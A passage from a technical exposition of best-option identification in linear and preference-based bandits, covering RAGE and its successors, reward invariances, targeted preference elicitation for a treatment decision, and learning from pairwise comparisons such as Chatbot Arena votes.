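With more than two options, the ideal allocation depends on θ, so the learner has to adapt. RAGE (Randomized Adaptive Gap Elimination), the algorithm of Fiez and colleagues, does this in rounds. Let K be the number of options in Z. Round t has six steps:

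1. **Active set.** Take all the options that earlier rounds have not eliminated.
2. **Design.** Find the allocation over X that minimises the largest variance factor of any difference between two active options. Call this smallest value ρ_t.
3. **Length.** Set the number of queries to 2 · 4ᵗ · ρ_t · log(K²t²/δ), plus a margin for rounding.
4. **Rounding.** Turn the ideal shares into whole numbers of queries.
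5. **Fresh estimate.** Ask the queries and estimate θ by least squares from this round's answers alone.
6. **Elimination.** Drop every option that trails another active option by more than the margin of error for that pair.

RAGE stops when one option is left. The design in step 2 is the XY design for the active options, but it may use every query in X, even those about unattractive things. The length in step 3 makes the margin of error for every active pair at most 2⁻ᵗ in round t, which is 1/2 in the first round and 1/4 in the second. As in successive elimination, if no error exceeds its margin, the learner keeps the best option and drops every option whose gap is more than twice 2⁻ᵗ.

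An allocation may call for 3.7 queries of one kind and 0.4 of another, so it has to be rounded to whole numbers. Rounding everything down could leave a direction with no queries, and rounding everything up could add many queries if the design uses many kinds. Known procedures keep the largest variance within a factor 1 + ε of the ideal, as long as the round is long enough. The one that Fiez and colleagues used in their experiments needs at most (d(d + 1) + 2)/ε queries for d features. With ten features and ε = 0.2, that can be as many as 560 in each round. A more sophisticated procedure needs on the order of d/ε² queries.

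As in XY-Adaptive, starting each estimate afresh allows the narrower error bounds for fixed designs but discards all earlier answers. When ρ_t stays the same, each round is a little over four times as long as the one before, so the discarded rounds together are less than a third as long as the last one.

For the two houses, ρ_t is 4 in every round. At δ = 5%, ignoring the rounding margin, the first round takes about 140 queries. Its margin of error is 0.5, equal to the true gap, so RAGE stops there about half the time. Otherwise it makes about 740 new queries in a second round, which is almost always enough to decide between them. The average is about 510 queries, more than five times the small-δ limit of 96 and slightly more than the 480 calculated for uniform questions. But 480 is also a small-δ limit, and RAGE's stopping rule would need several times as many uniform questions, so the comparison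 doesn't favour them.

### Where the logarithms come from

The number of queries RAGE needs is close to the lower bound for a simple reason. At the start of round t, every active option has a gap of at most 4 · 2⁻ᵗ. Under the ideal allocation, the variance factor for the difference between the best option and a rival is at most ψ* times the squared gap, which is at most 16ψ*/4ᵗ. For two active rivals, the standard errors of their differences from the best option may add up, so the variance factor can be four times as large. This makes ρ_t at most 64ψ*/4ᵗ. Substituting this into the length of the round, the powers of 4 cancel, and each round takes at most

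128ψ* log(K²t²/δ)

queries, apart from rounding. RAGE doesn't know the ideal allocation, but the allocation it computes has at most this variance factor, since it minimises the same maximum.

If no gap exceeds 2, Fiez and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ RAGE names the best option and uses at most

c ψ* log₂(4/Δmin) log(K² log₂(4/Δmin)²/δ) + r log₂(4/Δmin)

queries, where c is a constant and r is the minimum that rounding requires.

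The factor log₂(4/Δmin) is an upper bound on the number of rounds. It would matter most if every round took equally many questions. For the two houses, the last round takes most of the questions, and Fiez and colleagues suspect that the factor is unnecessary in general. The K² inside the second logarithm appears because the margins must hold for all pairs of options at once. The log₂(4/Δmin)² beside it accounts for testing again in every round, as in successive elimination. RAGE's error allowances of δ/t² add up to more than δ, but for Gaussian noise the tail bound behind each margin overstates the error probability by a factor of at least two, so the total error probability stays below δ.

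These logarithms can be large at ordinary error rates. With 1,000 options, a smallest gap of 0.01 and δ = 5%, the second logarithm is about 21, while log(1/δ) is about 3. RAGE was still the first linear-bandit algorithm proved to come within logarithmic factors of the lower bound without letting δ go to zero. An earlier algorithm by Zohar Karnin reached the right rate as δ goes to zero, but Fiez and colleagues considered it impractical because it explores with a plain G-optimal design.

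### RAGE in simulations

Fiez and colleagues ran four experiments with δ = 5%, repeating each 20 times, and no algorithm returned the wrong option. On the benchmark with e₂, RAGE was competitive with an oracle given θ. LinGapE, the leader-and-challenger method from the last section, did well with few features and options but fell behind as their number grew.

Two further experiments tested for weaknesses that the benchmark doesn't reveal. The first used two features and an increasing number of similar options with gaps of about 0.3, plus one option that was a poor choice but an informative query. LinGapE's total number of queries grew in proportion to the number of options, because it starts by querying each of them once. RAGE could concentrate on the informative query and learn about all the similar options together. The second experiment drew options at random from a sphere in five dimensions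 and made the two closest ones the top two. RAGE needed far fewer queries than ALBA, which is designed to estimate the options' values instead of the differences between them.

In the transductive experiment, the learner could query only the d single features e₁ to e_d. The options were d/2 pairs of near-copies, as in the last section, e_j and cos(0.1)e_j + sin(0.1)e_{j+d/2}. The person cared only about e₁, so the closest rival to e₁ was its near-copy, which scored 0.005 lower. Existing linear-bandit algorithms could not handle queries that differed from the options, so Fiez and colleagues compared RAGE with a static XY design and with an oracle. RAGE needed far fewer queries than the static design.

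The formula for ψ* explains why. With d = 10, the ideal allocation gives about 94% of its queries to e₆, the feature that distinguishes e₁ from its copy, and ψ* is about 445. The static design, which must cover all five pairs, gives e₆ less than 2% of its queries, and its largest ratio of variance to squared gap is about 22,000. Once RAGE has eliminated the other four pairs, it can move nearly all its queries to e₆.

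### When many options are nearly the same

The K² in RAGE's guarantee comes from a union bound, which adds up the error probabilities of all the comparisons as if no two could fail together. If a thousand options are almost identical, their estimates are almost always wrong together, so the bound counts nearly the same error a thousand times.

Katz-Samuels, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Process Approach to the Union Bound*, replace the count of options with a measure of how their errors vary together. Let η be a vector of independent standard Gaussian noise. For an allocation λ, the term (z* − z)ᵀA(λ)^(−1/2)η has the same distribution as the error in the estimated difference between z* and z, scaled to a single query. They divide it by the gap, take the largest ratio over all rivals, average over the noise and square the result:

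γ* = min over λ of (E[max over rivals z of (z* − z)ᵀA(λ)^(−1/2)η/Δ_z])².

A classical inequality for Gaussian noise says that such a maximum rarely exceeds its average by much, and that the excess depends on the largest single variance, not on the number of terms. The learner therefore pays once for the average maximum and pays separately for confidence. The total is of order

γ* + ψ* log(1/δ),

where a union bound would give ψ* log(K/δ). Up to a constant factor, γ* is never larger than ψ* log K, and it is also at most dψ*. For options with independent errors, the maximum really does grow with the number of options, roughly as √(2 log K), so the geometric measure saves little. It saves most when many options share their errors.

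Katz-Samuels and colleagues also prove that a learner who knows θ, fixes its queries in advance and recommends the option with the highest least-squares estimate needs at least a constant multiple of this total. An adaptive learner can do better on some problems, including ordinary best-arm identification, but the researchers knew of no setting in which the best adaptive algorithm improved on this total by more than a factor of order log d.

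Their algorithm, Peace, works in rounds like RAGE but chooses its design to keep the new total small. Its guarantee matches that total apart from a logarithmic factor and an additional term of order d. In one test with two features, the options lay along a short arc, so the differences between them all pointed in nearly the same direction and one fact about θ was enough to rank them. As the number of options rose from a thousand to a million, Peace needed the same number of queries, while the number RAGE needed grew in proportion to log K.

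The improvement matters most when options are combinations of parts, because the number of combinations grows very quickly. There are more than 80 billion ways to pair 14 workers with 14 jobs, and the logarithm of that number is about 25, while the term for 95% confidence is only about 3. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested a problem of this size in which each query measured one pairing and each option was a complete assignment. Each pairing in the best assignment was worth 1, and each pairing in its closest rival was worth 1 − h. An earlier method, CLUCB, needed on the order of 14/h² queries, whereas a version of Peace needed on the order of 1/h². Elfving's theorem gives the same rate as Peace, because the two assignments differ in 28 pairings and have a gap of 14h, which makes the ratio 28²/(14h)² = 4/h².

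This version of Peace never lists the assignments. It needs only a routine that finds the best assignment for any given weights, and many such problems have one. The same work contains a fixed-budget version. In a test of advertising layouts with three slots and six variants each, it was 30% more likely than uniform sampling to find the best layout after 10,000 queries.

### When some answers are noisier than others

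A buyer may have clear views about price but give erratic answers about "character". *Experimental Designs for Heteroskedastic Variance* (Weltz, Fiez and colleagues, 2023) lets the noise variance σ_x² depend on the query's features. The lower bound then divides each query's contribution to A(λ) by that query's variance, so a noisy query counts for less.

Suppose answers about the garden have variance 9 and answers about the garage have variance 1. The best shares of queries are proportional to the standard deviations, 3 to 1, which makes the variance factor (3 + 1)² = 16. At δ = 5%, the limit is about 380 queries, compared with 480 for an even split. A cautious learner that treats every answer as having variance 9 would need about 860.

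Unequal noise can also change which question is best. Weltz and colleagues show that, in a three-option version of the benchmark, if answers about e₂ are much noisier than the rest, the learner should ask almost entirely about the two contenders instead. Ignoring the difference in noise can multiply the number of queries by up to κ, the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest.

The learner rarely knows the variances, so the algorithm H-RAGE estimates them first. It uses half of the initial queries to estimate θ and the other half to measure how much the answers differ from the predictions. It then runs rounds like RAGE's, giving more weight to the more reliable answers. The first stage adds on the order of κ²d² log(|X|/δ) queries, where |X| is the number of available queries, but this number doesn't grow as the gaps shrink. With κ = 20 and ten features, κ²d² is 40,000, so the guarantee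 is useful only for hard problems. In all three experiments, each averaged over 100 simulations, H-RAGE needed fewer queries than RAGE.

### When the whole scale shifts

A person in a good mood may rate everything a point higher than the day before. *Nearly Optimal Best Arm Identification for Semiparametric Bandits* (Kim, 2026) models this with an unknown baseline ν_t added to the answer in round t. The baseline can change arbitrarily within limits and may depend on earlier answers, but it is the same whichever query the learner picks in that round.

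RAGE can fail completely under such shifts. Kim tested it on a version of the benchmark with ten features and a true θ of 2e₁, where the close rival was about 0.98e₁ + 0.20e₂ and the baseline averaged 1. The shift raises the average rating of e₁ from 2 to 3 and that of e₂ from 0 to 1. A linear model fitted to those ratings gives the rival a value of 0.98 × 3 + 0.20 × 1 = 3.14, more than the 3 it gives e₁. RAGE stopped after about 22,000 queries on average and was wrong in all 100 runs. When it allowed for noise with three times the standard deviation, it averaged about 200,000 queries and was still wrong every time. Kim's algorithm, SP-BAI, took about 188,000 queries and made no mistakes.

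SP-BAI draws each query at random from fixed shares within a round. Before estimating θ, it subtracts the average features of those queries from each query's features. The baseline is independent of which query is drawn, so its effect cancels on average, although its variation still adds noise. Only differences between queries carry information. Accordingly, Kim's lower bound is of order ψ* log(1/δ), with ψ* calculated after subtracting one reference query from every query in X. The choice of reference changes ψ* by at most a factor of 4. SP-BAI matches the bound up to logarithmic factors and an additional term of order d².

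For the two houses, asking about the garden and the garage in random order already cancels the baseline, and the variance factor is still 4. But suppose the second house has no garage, so the garden is the only difference. Ratings of single attributes then show whether the buyer prefers a garden to, say, a balcony, but not whether a garden is better than nothing. So ψ* is infinite unless the assistant can also ask a neutral reference question, such as how the buyer would rate a house with none of the attributes.

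Kim also used real ratings of eight jokes by 50,699 people, some of whom rate nearly everything high and others nearly everything low. Each query drew a random person's rating of one joke, and the permitted error was 10%. Over 100 runs, SP-BAI found the best joke 97% of the time with about 61,500 ratings on average. An earlier method for shifting baselines needed 266,700, and ordinary elimination, with its noise setting chosen afterwards to suit the data, needed 105,900. On 100 random options with ten features, SP-BAI used more queries than the earlier method, about 2.0 million compared with 1.5 million, but was wrong in 1% of runs instead of 10%.

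A shifting baseline leaves the person's preferences between options unchanged. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Non-Stationary Linear Bandits* (Maynard-Zhang, Jamieson and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder case in which θ itself changes and the learner must find the option that is best on average over a fixed number of rounds.

Asking the person to compare two options avoids the baseline problem, since a good mood raises both ratings equally. Comparisons also fit the transductive framework. *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model* (2020) treats a comparison of options z and z′ as a query with features z − z′, and the answer is a choice between the two instead of a number.

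## Which differences in reward can change the choice?

The house buyer in the last section had ten unknown weights, but the choice depended only on whether the weight on a garden exceeded the weight on a garage. The assistant only had to learn the sign of the difference between those two weights. Other choices in the linear reward model simplify in the same way, though usually not as much.

### Cones of tastes that lead to the same choice

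Soare and colleagues assign each option z a cone containing every θ with (z − z′)ᵀθ ≥ 0 for each rival z′. The cone's boundaries lie on planes through the origin where z ties with a rival. The cones depend only on the options, so an assistant can compute them before it asks anything.

For the dinner menu of soup (−0.8, 1), tofu (0.9, 1) and curry (0.9, −1), with θ₁ as the weight on spiciness and θ₂ as the weight on plant-based protein, the cones are:

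| Best dish | Weights for which it is best | Share of all directions of θ |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | θ₁ < 0 and θ₂ > 0.85θ₁ | 36% |
| Tofu | θ₁ > 0 and θ₂ > 0 | 25% |
| Curry | θ₂ < 0 and θ₂ < 0.85θ₁ | 39% |

The diner from the first section, with weights (−1, 2), should get the soup. So should a diner with weights (−5, −4), who dislikes plant-based protein but dislikes spicy food even more. An assistant learning their rewards would have to find out how these two diners differ, but one that only orders dinner can treat them alike.

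To learn the choice, the assistant only has to find the cone that contains θ, not the exact value of θ, which no number of noisy answers can determine. The distance from θ to the nearest boundary determines how precise the estimate has to be. For the first diner that distance is 1, so any estimate less than 1 away from θ leads to the soup. For the second diner it is only 0.19, because the curry is nearly as good. If the assistant's uncertainty is equal in all directions, the second diner has to answer about 28 times as many questions as the first. Errors parallel to a boundary can't move the estimate across it, which is why the linear hardness ψ* counts only the variance of differences between options.

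### Changes that never matter

Adding the same constant to every option's value leaves the best option unchanged, even if the constant varies with the situation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which presents a method for training language models on people's comparisons, shows that adding any function of the prompt to the reward of every answer changes neither the probabilities of people's preferences under the standard model of comparisons nor the best policy for the training objective. Comparing answers to the same prompt can't reveal such a constant, but the system doesn't need it to choose an answer.

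Changing θ in some directions has the same effect as adding a constant to every option's value. If zᵀv is the same for every option z, adding v to θ changes all the values by the same amount. Changing the weights on the eight attributes that the two houses share is an example. The differences among K options span at most K − 1 dimensions, so a choice between two options depends on one number even if each has a thousand features.

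Multiplying θ by a positive number doesn't change the best option either, because every gap grows or shrinks by the same factor. But if the noise stays the same, larger gaps make the best option easier to find. Doubling θ doubles the gaps and divides ψ* by four.

When actions are taken in sequence, two reward functions can differ at every step and still lead to the same choices. Suppose a designer assigns a number, called a potential, to every state a robot can be in. At each step, the designer adds the new state's potential to the reward and subtracts the old state's, discounting the new potential if later rewards are discounted. Over a whole trajectory, these additions cancel except for the potential of the starting state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that this "potential shaping" shifts the expected return of every policy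 by the same amount. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), potential shaping and positive rescaling of the reward correspond exactly to adding a constant to the return and rescaling it.

### Only the best option's neighbours set the difficulty

Some rivals are irrelevant too. If each option is a point in feature space, only an option at a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing all the points, can be the unique best for some θ. Maynard-Zhang and colleagues call two corners adjacent if an edge joins them, which means that for some θ those two tie for first place, ahead of all the other corners. The cones of adjacent options share a whole face. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (2019) uses the same idea for games in which the learner's feedback may differ from its losses. Such a game is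 easy if the learner can estimate the difference in loss between neighbouring actions by playing only those actions.

An option that beats all its neighbours is the best overall. To see why, start at the corner z*. The step from z* to any other option z is a sum of steps along the edges that leave z*, each multiplied by some α_y ≥ 0:

z − z* = Σ α_y (y − z*), where the sum runs over the neighbours y of z*.

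If the value falls along every edge, it must also fall from z* to z.

Maynard-Zhang and colleagues use the same equation to prove that only the options adjacent to the best one, its neighbours, determine ψ*. Dividing the difference z* − z by its gap gives a weighted average of the neighbours' differences, each divided by its own gap. A weighted average of several estimates can't have a larger variance than the most uncertain of them, so for every allocation, the ratio of variance to squared gap for z is no larger than the largest ratio among the neighbours. The proof doesn't depend on which queries produced the variance, so it also covers transductive designs.

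Take three options, z₁ = (1, 0), z₂ = (0, 1) and z₃ = (0.5, 0.5), and let θ = (1, 0.5). Their values are 1, 0.5 and 0.75, so z₃ is the runner-up. It lies halfway between the other two, so its value is always their average and it can never beat both. In the terminology of *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), it is "degenerate", meaning that it can tie for best but never win outright. The best allocation splits the queries equally between z₁ and z₂:

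| Rival | Difference from z₁ | Gap | Variance factor | Variance ÷ squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₂ | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 4 | 16 |
| z₃ | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 | 1 | 16 |

The gap for z₃ is half as large, but so is the typical error in estimating it. Both rivals tie with z₁ when θ₁ = θ₂, so ruling out one rules out the other. ψ* is 16 with or without z₃, and T* is 32. If the three options shared no features, the runner-up's small gap would raise T* to about 137.

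Moving z₃ outwards to (0.6, 0.6) makes it a corner adjacent to z₁ and the best option for people who care about both features nearly equally. Its gap falls to 0.1 and ψ* rises to 100. Whether a close runner-up makes the problem harder therefore depends on its position as well as its gap.

Adjacency doesn't reduce ψ*, so it doesn't directly help methods that already aim for the ideal shares, but it does help a learner that must fix its queries in advance. With 1,000 options spaced evenly around a circle, for example, the XY design controls the error in all 499,500 pairwise differences, although only 1,000 of the pairs are adjacent. If the queries are spread evenly around the circle, the largest variance of an estimated difference between adjacent options is about 1/100,000 of the largest among all pairs.

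Maynard-Zhang and colleagues build a fixed-budget algorithm on this idea for the case in which θ changes over time. It minimises the largest variance among adjacent pairs and asks its queries in random order. Its error and their lower bound both fall exponentially with the budget, but the constants in the exponents differ by a factor of 144, which leaves a lot of room for improvement at realistic budgets. The benefit of comparing only adjacent pairs also depends on the options. With two features, no corner has more than two neighbours, however many options there are. But any two of the ten unrelated weekend plans can tie for first place, so all ten are neighbours and adjacency excludes none.

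### When options have several scores

A person may judge a plan by several criteria, such as enjoyment and cost. Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier*, study queries that return a separate score for each criterion, each with independent noise of variance 1. For two options, let d be the list of true differences between their scores. Then

T* = 8/dist²,

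where dist is the distance from d to the nearest list of differences that would change the correct answer. This is the earlier formula for two options with a single score, 8/Δ², with the distance in place of the gap.

The correct answer depends on how the person combines the criteria. They may use a weighted sum, or a priority order in which later criteria only break ties. The learner may also have to report the Pareto set, which contains every option for which no other option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The table applies the formula to two plans with four criteria.

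| Differences d | What the learner must find | dist² | T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Best plan by equally weighted sum | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1, −1) | Best plan by equally weighted sum | 1 | 8 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Pareto set (both plans) | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Best plan by priority order | 1 | 8 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0.1) | Pareto set (first plan only) | 0.01 | 800 |

All five problems have four criteria, but T* ranges from 2 to 800. In the third row, the Pareto set changes only if one plan catches up on two criteria at once, so evidence from both criteria adds up. In the last row, a small change in the fourth criterion is enough to change the Pareto set.

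The feedback also affects how many queries the learner needs. Suppose each query returns only one criterion of one plan, and all four differences are 1. Finding the Pareto set then takes four times as many queries as before, because the learner has to check every criterion. Finding the best plan by priority order takes no more than before, because the learner needs to ask only about the first criterion. Xue and colleagues conclude that difficulty depends on the target and the feedback as well as the number of criteria.

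Prior knowledge can also remove alternatives. If the learner knows that one of the two plans is better on every criterion, but not which one, T* for the priority order falls from 8 to 2 when all four differences are 1. The learner has to know this beforehand, because four estimates with the same sign don't rule out the other alternatives.

The savings look smaller when one counts individual scores instead of queries. In the first row of the table, T* is 2, compared with 8 for a single criterion, but each query asks for four scores. If a person takes four times as long to give four scores as to give one, no time is saved. Large savings also seem uncommon in practice. Xue and colleagues derived 48 two-option problems from ratings of four language models on five criteria. For most of the weighted-sum and Pareto problems, T* was higher than for the easiest single criterion.

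### Choosing questions for a treatment decision

The usual method chooses comparisons that maximise the expected information about all the reward's parameters. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that this can waste questions, because many parameters lead to the same behaviour. Their method lets a designer specify when two rewards count as equivalent, for example when they rank all behaviours identically, and learns the reward only up to that equivalence. It did better than the usual criterion in a synthetic task, an assistive-robotics task and a language task.

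*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to medicine. Two common drugs for Parkinson's disease, levodopa and dopamine agonists, affect different symptoms, so choosing between them requires judging which symptoms matter more. A clinician sees two outcome profiles, each with 13 symptom scores, and says which is better. The quantity of interest, Ψ, is the probability that a patient on the agonist would have a better outcome than a similar patient on levodopa. The agonist is the better choice if Ψ exceeds one half. The paper's criterion picks the comparison expected to give the most information about Ψ, averaged over the patients to be treated.

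An example from the study shows how this differs from learning the whole preference rule. A treatment improves mobility for everyone, but it improves pain relief in half of the cases and worsens it by the same amount in the other half. The effects on pain relief average to zero, so the decision depends only on whether the clinician values mobility. A question about pain relief alone would reveal something about the clinician's preferences and about each individual case, but it would not help with the decision.

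Giordani and colleagues tested the criterion on a partly simulated group of 2,000 patients, with 1.37 million candidate comparisons between real outcome profiles. A simulated clinician answered the questions. In two of the three scenarios, the agonist reduced tremor but impaired cognition, more so in older patients and after longer treatment. In the third, the two drugs had nearly the same effects. They compared their criterion with random questions and two standard criteria, BALD and EPIG. BALD selects comparisons expected to give the most information about the whole preference rule, while EPIG selects those expected to best help predict the clinician's answer for each pair of treated and untreated outcomes separately. Every method started with the same 20 random comparisons. The table shows the mean squared error in Ψ after 80 comparisons, in thousandths, averaged over 15 runs.

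| Difference between drugs | Random | BALD | EPIG | Targeted at Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Mild | 10.6 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Strong | 24.3 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 1.3 |

When the difference was mild, the targeted criterion was more accurate after 80 comparisons than EPIG after 100 or BALD after 120. It also led to better treatment choices, with about a third of EPIG's regret and about a quarter of BALD's. Regret weights each wrong choice by how clear the right one was. The advantage over EPIG shrank with more comparisons, and after 150 the targeted criterion's error was 0.3 and EPIG's was 0.4. When the difference was tiny, the three criteria did equally well.

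BALD does not use the patients' outcomes, so it selected the same questions and produced the same preference rule in all three scenarios, but its error in Ψ ranged from 1.3 to 18.3 across them. In the mild scenario, its accuracy in predicting the clinician's answers to new comparisons was within about one percentage point of the other two criteria's from 80 comparisons onward. Accuracy on new comparisons is therefore a poor guide to whether a learned reward is good enough for a particular decision.

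The simulated clinician answered according to the kind of model that all the methods assumed, and real clinicians may be less consistent or disagree with one another. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) compared elicitation methods and found a less clear-cut result. Its method also looks for the best alternative instead of estimating every priority equally well, and adapting the questions helped most in large problems with few questions. But when the method and its strongest competitor used the same stopping rule, greater accuracy came with more questions, and neither was better on both.

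The criterion of Giordani and colleagues also rewards any information about the size of Ψ, although a doctor only needs to know whether Ψ is above or below one half. It can therefore select questions that distinguish 0.8 from 0.9 for a patient whose treatment is already clear.

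## What changes when people answer with comparisons?

The clinician in the last section chose between two outcome profiles and never gave a score. Many systems that learn from people collect comparisons like this, because people often find it easier to pick the better of two options than to score each one consistently. A transductive design can choose which pairs to show, representing a comparison between options z and z′ by the features x = z − z′. How much an answer reveals depends on the difference between the two options' rewards.

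### How much one answer reveals

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person prefers z to z′ with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−xᵀθ)).

This fixes the unit of reward. When two options differ by 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time.

Let r be 1 if the person picks z and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the answer is r·xᵀθ − log(1 + exp(xᵀθ)), and its derivative with respect to θ is (r − p)x. The variance of this derivative is the Fisher information, which determines how precisely a large number of answers can estimate θ. Since r has variance p(1 − p), one comparison contributes

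p(1 − p) xxᵀ

to the matrix A, where a numerical answer with noise of variance 1 would contribute xxᵀ.

| Reward difference | Chance of picking the better option | p(1 − p) | Answers needed to match one answer at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 38 |

With a difference of 5, the person picks the better option about 993 times in 1,000, and with a difference of 6 about 998 times. The learner needs a great many answers to tell these two cases apart.

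When a comparison is lopsided, a few answers are enough to settle which of the two options is better. The average evidence per answer against a tie is d(p, ½) = p log(2p) + (1 − p) log(2(1 − p)), which is 0.33 for a difference of 2 and 0.65 for a difference of 5. Dividing log(1/δ) by these figures gives about 9 and 5 answers at δ = 5%, compared with about 2,400 for a difference of 0.1. But lopsided comparisons reveal little about the size of the difference, which the learner needs to predict choices between other options.

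With numerical answers, exaggerating a difference always helps, which is why e₂ was a good query in the linear benchmark. With comparisons, it can make a query less informative. The diner with weights (−1, 2) prefers the tofu at (0.9, 1) to the curry at (0.9, −1) by 4. The two dishes differ by two units of plant-based protein, so comparing them gives 0.0177 × 2² = 0.071 of information about the weight on protein. Comparing the tofu with an equally spicy dish at (0.9, 0) halves the contrast but gives 0.105 × 1² = 0.105, about 50% more. Along a single feature like this, the best contrast produces a reward difference of about 2.4, where the person picks the better option 92% of the time.

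Comparing two equally good options is most useful when the options are very different. For this diner, a mild dish at (−1, 0) and a spicy, protein-rich one at (1, 1) are both worth 1. Comparing them gives the full factor of 0.25 along a long difference vector, (2, 1). We can use the answers to estimate how the diner trades spiciness against protein, but not the overall size of the weights, which doesn't affect which option is best.

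### Designs for choices instead of numbers

The simplest designs leave out the factor p(1 − p). *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) uses a D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant of A(λ) and so shrinks the volume of the region of plausible θ. Each query shows a person a list of answers to one question, and the person rates or ranks the answers. The paper extends Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem from single options to lists. The design with the largest determinant also minimises the largest total variance of any list, and that minimum is again d. The design needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different lists.

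In one example, there are L lists of two items, and only one list contains a certain feature. Equal sampling shows that list once in L queries, so the learner's error grows with the number of lists. The D-optimal design shows it half the time, however many lists there are. When people rate the items, the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs after n queries is at most 2 Σ exp(−Δ²n/4d), where the sum is over all pairs within lists and Δ is the difference in reward between the two items in a pair.

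The whole design is ready before the first answer arrives, which is convenient when sending annotators a batch of questions. But it treats a pair with a reward difference of 5 the same as a tie, and it doesn't concentrate on the pairs hardest to order. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be the best design for ranking.

A logistic design replaces A(λ) with

H(λ, θ) = Σ λ_x p_x(1 − p_x) xxᵀ,

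where p_x is the probability for comparison x. Kwang-Sung Jun and colleagues built RAGE-GLM on this matrix in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model*. Like RAGE, it eliminates options in rounds, but each round's design uses the θ estimated in the previous round. Even with only two options, where RAGE can compute its allocation before asking anything, a logistic learner needs a rough idea of θ to know which comparisons are lopsided.

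The error bounds also become harder to prove. For Gaussian noise, the margin of error is the standard error times √2 times the square root of a logarithm. The bound of Jun and colleagues has 2.4 in place of √2, so it needs nearly three times as many answers for the same margin. It holds only after a warm-up whose length grows in proportion to 1/κ₀, where κ₀ is the smallest p(1 − p) among the available comparisons. The value of 1/κ₀ is 9.5 if the largest reward difference is 2, 150 if it is 5, and about 22,000 if it is 10. A few very lopsided pairs in the pool can therefore make the guarantee useless, even if the learner would rarely ask about them.

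### Combining ratings with comparisons

Goldberger and Rudi criticised top-two rules for having no clear way to choose between ratings and comparisons. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer one for options that share features, in *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback*. They treat both kinds of answer as evidence about the same θ. A rating of option z adds information along z, a comparison of z with z′ adds information along z − z′, and a single matrix holds the sum. Their version of Track-and-Stop jointly computes the share of queries for every possible rating and comparison, and can account for differences in price. RAGE-GLM already covers the case where both kinds of answer follow the same logistic curve, but the hybrid method also allows other combinations, such as numerical ratings alongside choices.

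Mixing ratings with comparisons helps when one kind of answer is nearly always the same. Suppose a diner rates dishes with a thumbs up or down, and the probability of a thumbs up is a logistic function of the dish's value. Two dishes with values of 4 and 4.5 would each get a thumbs up at least 98% of the time. Estimating the difference between their values to a given precision takes about 70 times as many ratings as direct comparisons.

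Zeng and colleagues tested the method on simulated problems with 2 to 12 features, one more option than features, and δ = 5%. For every number of features, it needed fewer queries, averaged over 30 runs, than RAGE-GLM and than versions that used only ratings or only comparisons. When one kind of answer cost up to three times as much as the other, the cost-aware version shifted towards the cheaper kind and reduced the total cost.

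The method discounts the information in every answer to guarantee its error rate. With the experiments' settings, it divides a rating's information by 6 and a comparison's by 11, apart from a common factor, so it favours ratings more than the answers justify. It also minimises the largest variance among the leader's rivals without dividing by each rival's gap. In the example of ten weekend plans with one close runner-up, if it could ask only for numerical ratings, it would treat all nine rivals as equally close, and the ratio of variance to squared gap would be 1,600 instead of the optimal 432.

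A more basic risk is that people may apply different preferences when they rate than when they compare. Someone might rate a healthy meal highly but pick a tastier one when the two are side by side. Zeng and colleagues warn that pooling ratings and comparisons can then invalidate the guarantee, and they have not yet tested the method on real answers.

### Choosing without a reward model

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every option has a reward. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) assumes only that one option is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other option more than half the time. The paper aims to find the best of several language models from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same request and choose one.

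In the votes on tasks involving images, Gemini 2.0 Flash beats Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beats Gemini 2.0 Flash. No set of rewards can produce such a cycle. Two of the four datasets that Gharat and colleagues used contain cycles. The Bradley–Terry model also implies that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. None of the four datasets satisfies this condition. All four do have a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more often than not.

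This is weaker evidence against reward models than it seems, because Gharat and colleagues treat the observed win rates as exact. Their example of a cycle in the image-generation data has win rates of 52%, 52% and 51%. Even after 10,000 votes, 51% is only two standard errors from an even split, so chance could easily produce the cycle.

Without rewards, the change-of-measure argument takes a simple form. For option m to be the Condorcet winner, it would have to win at least half its comparisons with every other option. The learner can therefore rule m out by showing that it loses to any one of them. If a comparison of m and n costs c_m + c_n, the lowest achievable cost for small δ is log(1/δ) times

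Σ over options m that are not best of [min over options n that beat m of (c_m + c_n)/d(p_mn, ½)],

where p_mn is the probability that m beats n. Gharat and colleagues prove that their version of Track-and-Stop reaches this cost as δ goes to zero.

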